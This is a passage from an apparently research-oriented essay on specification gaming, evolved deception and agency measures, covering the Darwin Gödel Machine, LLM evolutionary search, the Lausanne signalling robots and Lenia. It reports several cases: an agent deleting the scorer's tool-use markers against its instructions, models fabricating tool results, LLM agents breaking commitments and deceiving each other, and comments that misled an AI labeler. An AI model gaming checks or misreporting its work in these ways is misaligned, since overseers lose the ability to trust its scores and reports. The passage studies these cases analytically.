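*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the evolutionary loop to coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, writing and running code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. The language model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the program around it, including the agent's tools and workflow.

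The system keeps an archive that starts with one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well enough. An agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring agents turned out to be useful, because the ancestry of the best agent included two drops in score, much as some of Avida's populations went through harmful mutations before evolving EQU.

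After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse. Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering, such as editing a few lines of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

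A higher score alone would not rule out an exploit. Testing agents on a second benchmark gives better evidence, because a trick that exploits one scorer is unlikely to work on another. The best agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot's tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent. The best agent developed on Polyglot made a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20%.

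In a separate experiment, the system gamed its measure. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not, and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to reduce this hallucination. Their scorer relied on markers that the agent's own code recorded whenever it used a tool. One agent legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications because it had stopped recording the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The hallucination problem remained, but the scorer could no longer detect it.

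Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and found that gaming was more frequent when they left it visible. Hiding the code could not protect the scorer completely, because its evidence still came from a program that the agent could rewrite. As with GenProg's deleted files, the fix is to keep the evidence out of the agent's reach, so something outside the agent has to record its tool use.

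Sims had no way to tell his creatures what he meant by walking, but Zhang and colleagues could state their restriction in words, and an agent still broke it. This doesn't show that the language model was trying to defeat the measure. The edit replaced the markers with a more structured form of record, which a programmer might do for innocent reasons, and it would have earned the same perfect score whatever the reason.

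In the original system, agents look for improvements by following a fixed procedure that the researchers wrote. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built a successor whose agents can edit that procedure too. Some of the resulting improvements, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts, carried over from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading mathematics. Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-modifying system could in principle also change how it evaluates agents and chooses parents, but they kept both fixed in their main experiments. If agents could edit their own evaluation, a rising score would no longer be evidence that they had improved. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the productivity of its whole line of descendants. An undetected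 exploit in one agent could therefore raise its ancestors' ratings too.

### How often it happens

The 2018 collection shows that exploits happen in many kinds of systems, but not how often, since nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between the intended and the actual selection is "likely the most common way" that digital evolution surprises people, but this is an informed opinion. The scientific literature, on the other hand, makes exploits look rarer than they are, because researchers usually fix such problems and publish only the final experiment. The sequel by Dharna and colleagues has 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, but it doesn't show how often exploits happen either.

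*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined the scorers for five tasks used in evolutionary search with language models and found that three accepted programs that skipped most of the work. In the worst run of a task about scheduling database transactions, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it earned. On another task, the scorer used network details submitted by the program to calculate the cost of moving data, so a program could make its plan look cheap. Running the program again gave the same false cost, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the error. These results cover only five tasks and are better evidence of how many scorers can be exploited than of how often a typical run exploits them.

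*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which used language models to improve the performance of computer systems, found that exploits also became more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files instead of making limited edits. One program was meant to spread work evenly over the parts of a model known as experts, and did so by giving 97% of the experts no weight. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. One of them found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined what "length" meant for it. A separate AI critic caught many familiar loopholes before the runs began, but new exploits were still common.

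A single exploit can take over a population because its high score makes it the preferred parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that tries to prevent this by having a second AI agent inspect the code of each successful program and bar suspected exploits from becoming parents. This should stop the exploits that the inspector recognizes, but it also gives an advantage to any that it misses, as happened when Ofria deleted the organisms that failed his test.

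An AI inspector can be misled. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required, to cover every combination of skills. When the collection started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills. The second model labeled the puzzles accordingly, so the collection looked more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by giving the second model only the code, without the comments.

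## Robots that evolved misleading signals

Most of the exploits described so far misled a scoring program. Agents that share a world can also mislead each other, and whether they do should depend on whether they gain by it. A team in Lausanne, Switzerland, tested this by evolving groups of robots that could signal with lights, in the same world with and without a conflict of interest between the robots.

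### Food, poison and a blue light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed ten robots at random in an arena three meters square, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both sources glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each, which was gray for food and black for poison. In each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds it spent at the food and lost one for every 50 it spent at the poison.

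The robots had two tracks, a 360-degree camera, and a ring that could glow blue. Glowing carried no direct penalty. But only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs registered food, poison, and the amount of red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view. Each input connected directly to all three outputs, two for the tracks and one that switched the blue light on or off. The robot's genome stored the strengths of these 30 connections. Later experiments added a constant input, bringing the total to 33 connections. The robot's only memory was in the food and poison signals, which faded after it left the disc, halving about every 0.7 seconds.

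Each population of 100 groups of ten robots evolved in a physics simulator for 500 generations, starting from random genomes. The researchers then loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved the same way.

### Switching the conflict of interest on and off

Floreano and colleagues varied who was in a group and who got to reproduce. A group contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the 200 best robots out of 1,000, or all the robots in the 20 best groups. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, and another 20 times with the blue lights disabled.

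Robots are rivals only when they are unrelated and selected as individuals. A robot that helps its clones helps copies of its own genome, and when whole groups are selected, a robot reproduces only if its group does well. The table shows what evolved in each case. The percentages come from Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), and compare the robots' foraging scores with those of the same kind of group without lights.

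| | Best individuals reproduce | Best groups reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| **Related robots (clones)** | Honest signals, +16.7% | Honest signals, +14.1% |
| **Unrelated robots** | Misleading signals, −4.7% | Honest signals, +7.1% |

Honest signaling took two forms among clones selected as groups. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots lit up near the food and were attracted to blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Robots that signaled at the food scored about 30% higher, yet no population switched conventions during the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined the communication. A single run would therefore have ended with only one of the two conventions.

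When unrelated robots were selected as individuals, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs. In 17 of those runs, they were nevertheless attracted to blue light.

This is strong evidence that the conflict of interest caused the difference, because the arena, bodies, controllers and mutation rate stayed the same. Clones also have identical controllers, so a genome that produces a signal always meets the matching response, but this can't be the whole explanation because unrelated robots also evolved honest signals when they were selected as groups. Even in the runs without lights, the four kinds of group foraged with different success, and unrelated robots selected as groups did worst. Comparing raw scores between these kinds of group would therefore have confused the effect of communication with how efficiently each kind of selection improved foraging.

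Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) varied the degree of conflict in a follow-up experiment, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*. They mixed clones in different proportions in groups of eight robots to get five levels of relatedness, with 30 runs at each. Relatedness was the probability that a robot receiving a signal was the sender's clone. As relatedness rose, the signals became more reliable (a correlation of 0.58) and foraging scores increased. When they evolved robots that could not see blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on the scores, so it must have acted mainly through the signals.

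Biologists explain this pattern with a rule that goes back to W. D. Hamilton. Suppose that lighting up at the food costs a robot $C$ points and brings the rest of its group $B$ points in total. Selection favors lighting up when

$$rB>C.$$

Unrelated robots have an $r$ of zero, so no benefit to the others can offset the sender's loss. Selection favors the signal between clones whenever the others gain more than the sender loses.

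### How crowding gave the food away

Robots kept approaching a light even though their rivals mostly showed it away from food. To explain this, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, first took control of the lights away from the robots and had each light come on at random half the time. As the robots became better at finding food and staying there, they crowded around it, so more of the light came from near the food. From the tenth generation on, robots were significantly attracted to blue light, although no robot was signaling.

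To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue, and recorded the share of time, $p_q$, that the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$. The information index is

$$I=\frac{\ln 4-H}{\ln 4},\qquad H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4}p_q\ln p_q.$$

$I$ is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if its rank is always the same. If the food is in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, $I$ is about 0.12.

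The index peaked at the same value, in generation 16, when the researchers let unrelated, individually selected robots evolve their use of the light. Robots that lit up at the food were now attracting competitors, so selection reduced this behavior. The information fell steeply until about generation 46, and soon afterwards robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison or anywhere else. But the information never fell to zero in 500 generations, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light.

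Mitri and colleagues suggest that concealment weakens the selection pressure that produces it. When light carries little information about where the food is, other robots respond to it less, so a robot that lights up at the food loses less by doing so. Mutation keeps reintroducing such robots. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the concealment itself. The predicted link between how strongly robots responded to light and how strongly selection acted against lighting up was significant in only 11 of the 20 runs. Reducing mutation a hundredfold halfway through made robots light up near food a third less often, but light still carried as much information about the food, because the robots also foraged better and crowded more closely around it.

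This crowding matters for any world where agents can watch each other, because an agent that sends no messages can still reveal what it knows by where it goes. Researchers who read only the messages will miss this.

### Whether this was deception

The 2007 paper called the rivals' signals "deceptive". Mitri's thesis, which reuses much of that paper's text, drops the word and concludes that the robots concealed information but "did not evolve to deceive each other". National Geographic nevertheless reported the 2009 results under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*.

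In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis defend a functional definition of deception with three conditions: a sender sends a signal, the signal misleads the receiver, and the sender benefits from misleading the receiver. The last condition excludes accidents. Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, which Fallis and Lewis consider too narrow because it excludes insects that have evolved to mislead predators. When misleading the receiver benefits the sender, selection or learning can reinforce the signal.

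To apply this definition, we need to decide what to compare the receiver's situation with. An influential version by the philosopher Brian Skyrms measures costs and benefits against a receiver who knows the truth. By that standard, much mere concealment would also harm the receiver. Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's analysis counts some signals as deceptive that aren't. Mitri calls a signal deceptive if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that don't receive it. In Mitri's terms, a signal is merely unreliable if it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that receive an unintended cue, such as the random lights.

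The robots are a borderline case of deception even under Mitri's definitions. The rivals foraged 4.7% worse than robots without lights, and in the follow-up, unrelated robots that could see blue light scored lower than those that had evolved blind to it. Both results suggest deception. But robots with a slight attraction to the light scored as well as any others, so following it a little did no detectable harm. Mitri attributes the overall loss to the 2.3% of robots that were most strongly attracted or repelled, which scored almost nothing. Their low scores would reduce the average by only a little over 2%, about half of the observed loss.

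It is also unclear whether robots benefited from misleading others. The experiments show that staying dark at the food helped a robot when others were attracted to light, but they don't separately show that glowing elsewhere helped. Glowing carried no penalty, so robots might have kept doing it away from the food because nothing selected against it. When Mitri and colleagues deducted a few points for glowing, groups of less related robots glowed less than groups of more related ones, which did not happen without the penalty. One would expect this result if glowing brought unrelated robots little benefit. It is therefore well established that the robots evolved to conceal food, but functional deception is only plausible.

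None of these definitions requires intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a scale from animal research that runs from camouflage to tactical deception, such as bluffing in poker. A bluffing player has a belief about how the opponent will react, and would act differently if that belief changed. A Lausanne robot has no input that registers whether other robots can see its light, so covering their cameras would not change its rule for when to glow. Selection produced the behavior without the individual representing anyone it might fool, as with the Avida organisms that stopped copying under test.

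AI researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, takes its functional definition from work on animal signals and sets intentions aside. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts such definitions for classifying risks but argues that they are too coarse for explaining behavior. A language model may repeat a common misconception because its training makes that sentence likely, or it may choose a false statement for its effect on the listener. The functional definition is good enough for deciding whether to worry about an outcome, but deciding how to prevent it requires knowing the mechanism. Correcting the training data might stop the model from repeating the misconception without stopping it from choosing false statements for their effect.

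### Using the design with learning agents

The most useful thing to copy is the control over incentives. In a world of learning agents, a researcher could pay agent $i$ its own score, $s_i$, plus a fraction of everyone else's:

$$R_i=s_i+r\sum_{j\ne i}s_j.$$

An honest message that loses the sender $C$ and gains the others $B$ then changes the sender's reward by $rB-C$, the quantity in Hamilton's rule. The researcher can vary $r$ from 0 to 1 without changing the world, the instructions or the agents' abilities. If misleading messages become more common as $r$ falls, the conflict of interest is the likely cause. If they are just as common at $r=1$, the agents probably mislead each other for another reason, such as incompetence or habit.

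*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that give advice. The advisor knows a number between 0 and 1, and its interests differ from the receiver's by a bias, $b$, which the benchmark sets at five values from 0 to 0.12. A conflict of interest can make advice vague as well as false, and economic theory predicts how precise the advice can be at each bias if both sides act in their own interest. With no bias, the advisor can reveal the number exactly. At $b = 0.01$, the most informative advice distinguishes seven ranges, and at $b = 0.12$ only two, above and below 0.26. Researchers can judge a model's answers against these predictions.

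Such an experiment also needs the Lausanne controls. Disabling the message channel at each level of conflict shows whether communication helps or harms the group, and making receivers blind to messages shows whether an effect depends on them. Sending random messages shows how much the agents' behavior alone reveals. The researchers should measure what receivers can learn from the messages, because counting messages can be misleading. In Mitri and colleagues' follow-up, groups that signaled more scored higher when the robots were clones and lower when they were unrelated.

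Counting false statements has similar problems. In a game in *When Agents Lie* (2026), language-model agents announced whether they would choose an expensive or a cheap option, then made their choice. Agents running on the Llama model announced the expensive option and then chose the cheap one in 98.4% of trials of this game. Each earned 2.99 on average, compared with the 2.00 each would have earned if all had chosen the expensive option. It is therefore hard to say that their false announcements were deception that harmed the other agents.

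Language-model agents can provide evidence about intent that the robots couldn't. *When Agents Lie* reports that, in the conditions where agents broke the most commitments, more than 90% of the deviations appeared in private plans the agents had written beforehand. A written plan may not be the real cause of an action, so a stronger test would change what the agent believes about the receiver, such as whether the receiver can check the message, and see whether the message changes.

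The robots began with random genomes, so any signals they used evolved during the experiment. In contrast, *Evolving Deception* (2026) found deception rates above 0.84 among language-model agents in a bidding task before any evolution took place. To learn what competition adds, researchers have to measure this baseline and compare it with the same agents after they have adapted to worlds with and without a conflict.

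The robots' neural networks had only a few dozen connections and lacked most of what could make deception among learning agents more dangerous or easier to stop. Each robot's controller stayed fixed for life, so a robot that followed a light to the poison could not learn to distrust the light. The robots could not recognize individuals, so they could not track reputations or punish deceivers. Their only signal was a light that was on or off, and they could not plan a sequence of signals or adapt one to a particular receiver. The review *After 150 years of watching* cites the 2007 experiment as a sign that functionally deceptive behavior can arise in very simple systems. It concludes that researchers should compare how complex such behavior is, or how well it carries over to new contexts, and not just ask whether it occurs. To test whether deception carries over in learning agents, researchers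 would change the receivers, the channel and the task after training, then check whether the agents find new ways to mislead.

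## Lenia: deciding when a moving pattern is an agent with a goal

Lenia, a world built by Bert Chan, has only a grid of numbers and one rule for updating them. Some of the patterns that form on the grid hold together, move and steer past obstacles, and people who watch them readily call them creatures. Whether any of these patterns is an agent, and what goal it would have, depends on choices that researchers rarely have to make with the Lausanne robots, Tierra or Avida. The robots had separate bodies, each Tierra program has its own block of memory, and each Avida organism has its own cell, so it is clear where one individual ends and the next begins.

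### A smooth version of the Game of Life

Chan started from John Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. The best-known moving pattern is the glider, a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps.

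Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, makes all of this gradual. A cell's state, $A$, can be any number from 0 to 1. Its neighborhood is a disc that is usually more than ten cells in radius, and a set of weights called the kernel, $K$, makes some distances count more than others. The weighted average of the states in the disc, $K*A$, is the cell's neighborhood value. A growth function, $G$, turns this value into a number between −1 and 1, and the cell changes by a small fraction, $dt$, of that number:

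$$A^{t+dt}=\operatorname{clip}\bigl(A^t+dt\cdot G(K*A^t),\,0,\,1\bigr),\qquad G(u)=2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)-1.$$

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Orbium, a common Lenia glider, has settings close to $\mu=0.15$, $\sigma=0.015$ and $dt=0.1$. With these values, if a cell's neighborhood value is exactly 0.15, then $G=1$ and the cell gains 0.1. If the value is 0.12, then $G=2e^{-2}-1\approx-0.73$ and the cell loses about 0.07. In an empty neighborhood it loses the full 0.1. The cell grows only when its neighborhood value is within $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2}$, or about 0.018, of 0.15, and it shrinks when there is less or more matter nearby than that.

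The Game of Life is a special case of Lenia in which a cell's own state has half the weight of each neighbor's, $dt$ is 1, and a cell grows fully if the weighted average lies between 0.28 and 0.42 and shrinks fully otherwise. A dead cell with three live neighbors has an average of $3/8.5\approx0.35$, and a live cell with two or three has an average of 0.29 or 0.41. All other combinations fall outside the range.

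Chan catalogued more than 400 species of Lenia pattern in 18 families. He found many of them by changing the settings or the starting shapes and keeping patterns that survived, stayed stable, or were new or beautiful. So he did select these creatures, but by his own judgment instead of a formula.

### Searching with an image-language model

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) use an AI model to do much of this watching. Their method, ASAL, uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and pictures and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. A search program can therefore look for a world whose final picture matches a phrase such as "a caterpillar", or for a set of worlds that look as different as possible. In Lenia, the search for different-looking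 worlds produced many new patterns that resemble cells and bacteria under a microscope.

ASAL can also look for worlds that keep changing. If $z_T$ is CLIP's list of numbers for the picture at time $T$, the open-endedness score is the average over time of

$$1-\max_{T'<T}\langle z_T,z_{T'}\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the similarity of two lists. A world scores well if its pictures keep looking unlike any earlier picture from the same run. Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in the Game of Life's family, and Conway's rule came out in the top 5%. This is a reasonable check on the score, though the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules. They didn't try this search in Lenia, because early experiments suggested that novelty is hard to sustain there.

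A successor, ASAL++, does run in Lenia. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) added a second model, Gemma 3, which takes a video of the current world and generates the next target phrase. They started from nine phrases and ran eight rounds from each. When the search targeted only the newest phrase in each round, the average score was 0.052, so a typical picture had a similarity of about 0.95 to some earlier one. The last world scored 0.009 higher than the first on average (margin of error 0.004). When the search targeted the whole list of phrases, the gain was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the larger gain may not come from the new phrases, since by the last round the search had run for eight times as many steps as in the first.

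Gemma's tendencies also influenced the results. Starting from "a pepperoni pizza", it generated "pulsating bioluminescence", and Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data associated such pictures with biology.

The score uses CLIP to measure how new a whole image is. This covers only the novelty half of the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which also requires that an observer can learn to predict what comes next. The score also doesn't indicate whether a pattern is an agent. A glider that keeps steering skillfully around the same few walls would score poorly, while a drifting cloud that keeps changing shape might score well.

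### Matter that carries its own rules

Most Lenia creatures need different settings, and each grid has only one set, so different species can't meet. Matter can also appear from nothing and vanish, which is why most random settings soon leave the grid empty or fill it. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) changed both features in *Flow-Lenia*. Matter flows toward places where $G$ is higher and spreads out again where it becomes too crowded, but $G$ doesn't create or destroy it, so the total stays constant. They ran the same 105 random settings in both systems. Most produced compact patterns in Flow-Lenia, and empty grids or spreading patterns in Lenia.

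As it flows, each bit of matter in Flow-Lenia can also carry part of its own rule, a list of weights that sets how strongly it responds to each of several kernels. When matter with different weights flows into the same cell, a lottery that favors the larger amount determines which weights apply to all the matter there. Since the total amount of matter is fixed, a species can gain matter only by converting that of others, and no score determines which species last.

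Plantec and colleagues ran such worlds for 500,000 steps, with random mutations to small patches of the grid, and repeated each condition five times. Some species took over, others died out, and some settled next to each other without competing. The number of species rose more slowly than the mutation rate, which they take as a sign of competition. They expected more evolution in worlds where creatures had to find food, or where matter was regularly removed and replaced. Evolutionary activity, the kind of measure that Bedau and colleagues developed, was higher in both. But the total amount of matter can change in these two worlds, and activity is measured by counting matter. After dividing by the total, they found less activity than in the plain version.

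They acknowledge a more basic problem with these measurements, which count every distinct list of weights as a species. Two lists that differ imperceptibly count as two species, and a stable structure that looks like one creature often contains several lists. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) searches for interesting worlds using measures of the whole system. This avoids having to decide what an individual is, but anyone who wants to study agents has to make that decision.

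### Patterns that keep moving past obstacles

Many of Chan's gliders die when they hit something. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) looked for settings that produce sturdier gliders in a version known as Sensorimotor Lenia. They put obstacles on a separate layer of the grid, with a fixed rule that destroys any matter touching them. An obstacle affects a pattern only by damaging its shape, so the pattern can't detect it from a distance.

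The search program begins each round by choosing a target position. It takes the stored settings whose pattern ended up nearest to the target, then adjusts them and the starting shape so that the matter forms a disc there after 50 steps. It makes these adjustments using several random arrangements of obstacles, then stores the result. The targets gradually move farther away, first across open ground and then among the obstacles.

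Ten independent runs produced 1,600 settings, of which 486 gave moving patterns that held together. In 2,000-step tests with new obstacle positions, 261 of these patterns survived more than 95% of the time. Nine of the ten runs produced at least one such pattern. A random search that used the same number of simulations, 117,000, found only 30 moving patterns, 20 of which were equally robust. The guided search also found faster patterns, but those from the random search were about as likely to be robust on this test. When Hamon and colleagues left obstacles out of the search, the patterns were less robust, so including obstacles in the search improved robustness beyond what distant targets achieved alone.

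They then tested the ten best patterns in conditions that the search had not included. Nearly all survived on grids with as many as 48 obstacles, and they also got past hand-drawn walls and out of dead ends. Fast-moving obstacles destroyed more of them. Every pattern survived when cells updated at random moments instead of all together, and the patterns tolerated random noise up to a point. Most still worked when rebuilt from far fewer cells, although some died at 15% of the original scale.

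The search had dealt with only one pattern at a time, so what several copies did together was also new. Some kept apart even though they followed the same rule. Others drew together and traveled as a pair, and some collisions between two copies produced a third.

Hamon and colleagues also cut a piece out of a pattern by hand, and the pattern changed direction. No wall was involved, so this is good evidence that damage to the shape causes the turn. Such edits are easy because the grid contains the complete state of the world. The patterns are much less realistic than a robot or a language model, but an experimenter can see almost everything about them.

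### Where a glider begins and ends

A researcher who wants to know whether a glider pursues a goal must first decide which numbers on the grid make up the glider. *Looking for Complexity at Phase Boundaries in Continuous Cellular Automata* (2024) explains that a moving Lenia creature destroys matter behind it and recreates it in front, so tracking the matter doesn't identify the creature. Like a wave and unlike a robot, the creature no longer includes any of the cells it started with once it has traveled its own length.

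Hamon and colleagues use an automatic filter that accepts a pattern if it forms a single compact body and lasts long enough without vanishing or spreading across the grid. This works for a lone glider, but the traveling pairs are harder to classify. When a pair meets an obstacle, the two halves briefly separate, pass it and rejoin. The same recording can therefore show one agent that fails by breaking apart or two agents that both succeed by getting past intact. Hamon and colleagues concede that several of their analyses are subjective or rough estimates, and call for more formal definitions of agency.

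### Three measures of agency

Suppose the boundary is settled, and a glider runs into a wall that blocks its way on one side. It loses some matter, regrows on the open side and moves off in that direction. Researchers have proposed at least three ways to decide whether this behavior is goal-directed.

One way to decide is to test how reliably an outcome occurs despite disturbances. The AI safety researcher Alex Flint (2020) defined an optimizing system as any part of the world that reliably moves toward one of a few target configurations. The survival tests in Sensorimotor Lenia measure something similar, with an intact glider as the target configuration, and the best gliders do very well on them. But a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl also returns reliably to one configuration, and so does a motionless Lenia pattern that regrows after damage. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar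 and colleagues, 2022) adds that Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Researchers need that distinction to identify an agent in Lenia.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build instead on Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They write the supposed goal as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Their score is the amount by which this goal improves predictions of the system's choices over random guessing. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, equally often, and moves toward it with probability 0.8. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse that makes some mistakes also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is

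$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln\tfrac12\approx0.19.$$

A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores $\ln 2\approx0.69$, and one that moves at random scores 0. The strict definition of goal-directedness that the microbes and parasites failed to meet is an informal version of this measure.

We can apply the measure to the glider by having the wall block the left and right sides equally often and treating the direction of the turn as the choice. If the goal is "avoid the wall", a glider that always turns to the open side scores 0.69, while one that always turns right scores 0. But if the wall were always on the left, the second glider would also score 0.69, so a test with only one layout can't distinguish a glider that responds to the wall from one that always turns the same way.

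A high score also doesn't identify the goal. A glider that always turned into the wall would score 0.69 too, because its choices would be just as predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative sign. "Avoid the wall" and "avoid damage" predict the same turns as long as every wall does damage. A harmless wall would distinguish them. Walls affect a glider only through damage, so it should go straight through, and "avoid damage" would then be the better description.

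Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test: a system is an agent if it would change how it acts when its actions had different effects. In their example, someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

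The same reasoning applies to the glider. If a researcher altered the obstacle layer so that turning away from a wall destroyed the glider and pushing into the wall was safe, the glider would probably keep turning away until it broke up. Its rule is fixed and its shape tends to return to normal after each disturbance, so it has no obvious way to learn from one wall how to respond to the next. But a new search in the altered world would probably find different settings, just as the search without obstacles produced less robust gliders. By this test, the search and the glider together form an agent, but the glider alone does not.

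The table applies the three measures to four cases. The utility function in the third column is "avoid the wall".

| System | Reliable outcome despite disturbance | Score for prediction by a utility function | Adapts when its actions have different effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider that always turns to the open side and survives | High | 0.69 | No |
| Glider that always turns to the open side but breaks up half the time | Middling | 0.69 | No |
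| Motionless pattern that regrows after damage | High | No turns to predict | No |
| The search together with its gliders | High, with success in nine of ten runs | Depends on what counts as a choice | Yes |

The most useful measure depends on the worry. Robustness is the one to measure when the question is how hard it is to stop a behavior by interfering with it. The utility score is better for predicting what a system will do in a new layout, provided the earlier layouts varied enough. The causal test matters most before adding a safeguard, because a system that passes it may find a way around the safeguard, while a glider will run into it. A language model with fixed weights might pass this test on its own, since it can change its plan when it reads that an action now has a different effect.

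Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them. This fits Tierra, where the lineage of parasites was a better candidate for having a goal than any single parasite. So a researcher who finds no agent inside a test world should examine the selection or training process before concluding that nothing is being optimized.

### Misalignment requires an intended goal

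Suppose a glider slips through a gap in a ring of obstacles. It has done well if the researcher built the ring as an obstacle course, but it has escaped if the ring was meant as a cage. The rule, the pattern and the path are identical in both cases, so no measurement of the grid could show which description is right. Even a perfect score on an agency measure for "get out of the ring" wouldn't show whether anyone wanted the glider to get out. Chan wanted lifelike and unfamiliar patterns, and hardly anything a glider does could conflict with that.

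Researchers can recognize failures once they state what they want. Plantec and colleagues adjusted settings in both Flow-Lenia and the original Lenia to try to produce creatures that move quickly in one direction. This worked in Flow-Lenia, but in the original every resulting pattern exploded, meaning that it kept growing across the grid. Growth toward one side probably shifts a pattern's center in that direction, much as Sims's tall creatures covered ground by falling over. Because the researchers wanted a traveling creature, this looks like specification gaming. If Chan had found the same pattern while browsing random settings, it would have been just another example of a rule that makes matter spread.

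The search in Sensorimotor Lenia could have produced a similar mismatch, because it scored patterns only on where their matter was after 50 steps. The researchers wanted gliders that last, but a pattern that reached the target on time and then fell apart would still have scored well. Their survival tests ran 40 times as long, so they could catch such cases.

Hamon and colleagues also gave a finished glider a destination by adding another kind of matter to the grid. They tried random rules for how this matter affects the glider until they found some that made the glider follow it. A person can then lead the glider across the grid by moving a disc of this matter, although the extra rule sometimes makes the glider die or explode. The disc's position records where the person wanted the glider to go. A researcher could put walls or a second glider in the way, measure how far the glider strays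 from the disc, and remove the obstacles one at a time to find out which made it stray.

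## Neural-network agents evolved without a reward

A Lenia glider cannot detect a wall until the wall damages it. Agents controlled by neural networks can sense their surroundings and choose among actions, and two groups have evolved such agents without giving them a score. In *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), the agents can program machines. A team based at Harvard used simpler agents in much larger worlds. Both projects start with random networks, and offspring inherit their parent's network with small random changes. An agent can reproduce once it has collected enough resources.

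### JaxLife

Each cell of JaxLife's terrain holds energy and produces more at its own rate. Agents eat this energy and use it for everything they do. They can also change how fertile a cell is and send lists of numbers to their neighbors. Each agent's network has a memory, so the agent can react differently to the same situation the second time, but the network's connections don't change during the agent's life.

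The machines, called robots, do not eat or reproduce. They can do most of what agents can, act several times per agent turn, and follow a program that incoming messages overwrite. Lu and colleagues wrote programs by hand that made robots fertilize land, patrol a line, carry agents and relay signals. They also arranged robots to run Rule 110, a simple grid rule that can in principle carry out any computation. These examples show what robots could do if programmed well, but evolution did not produce them.

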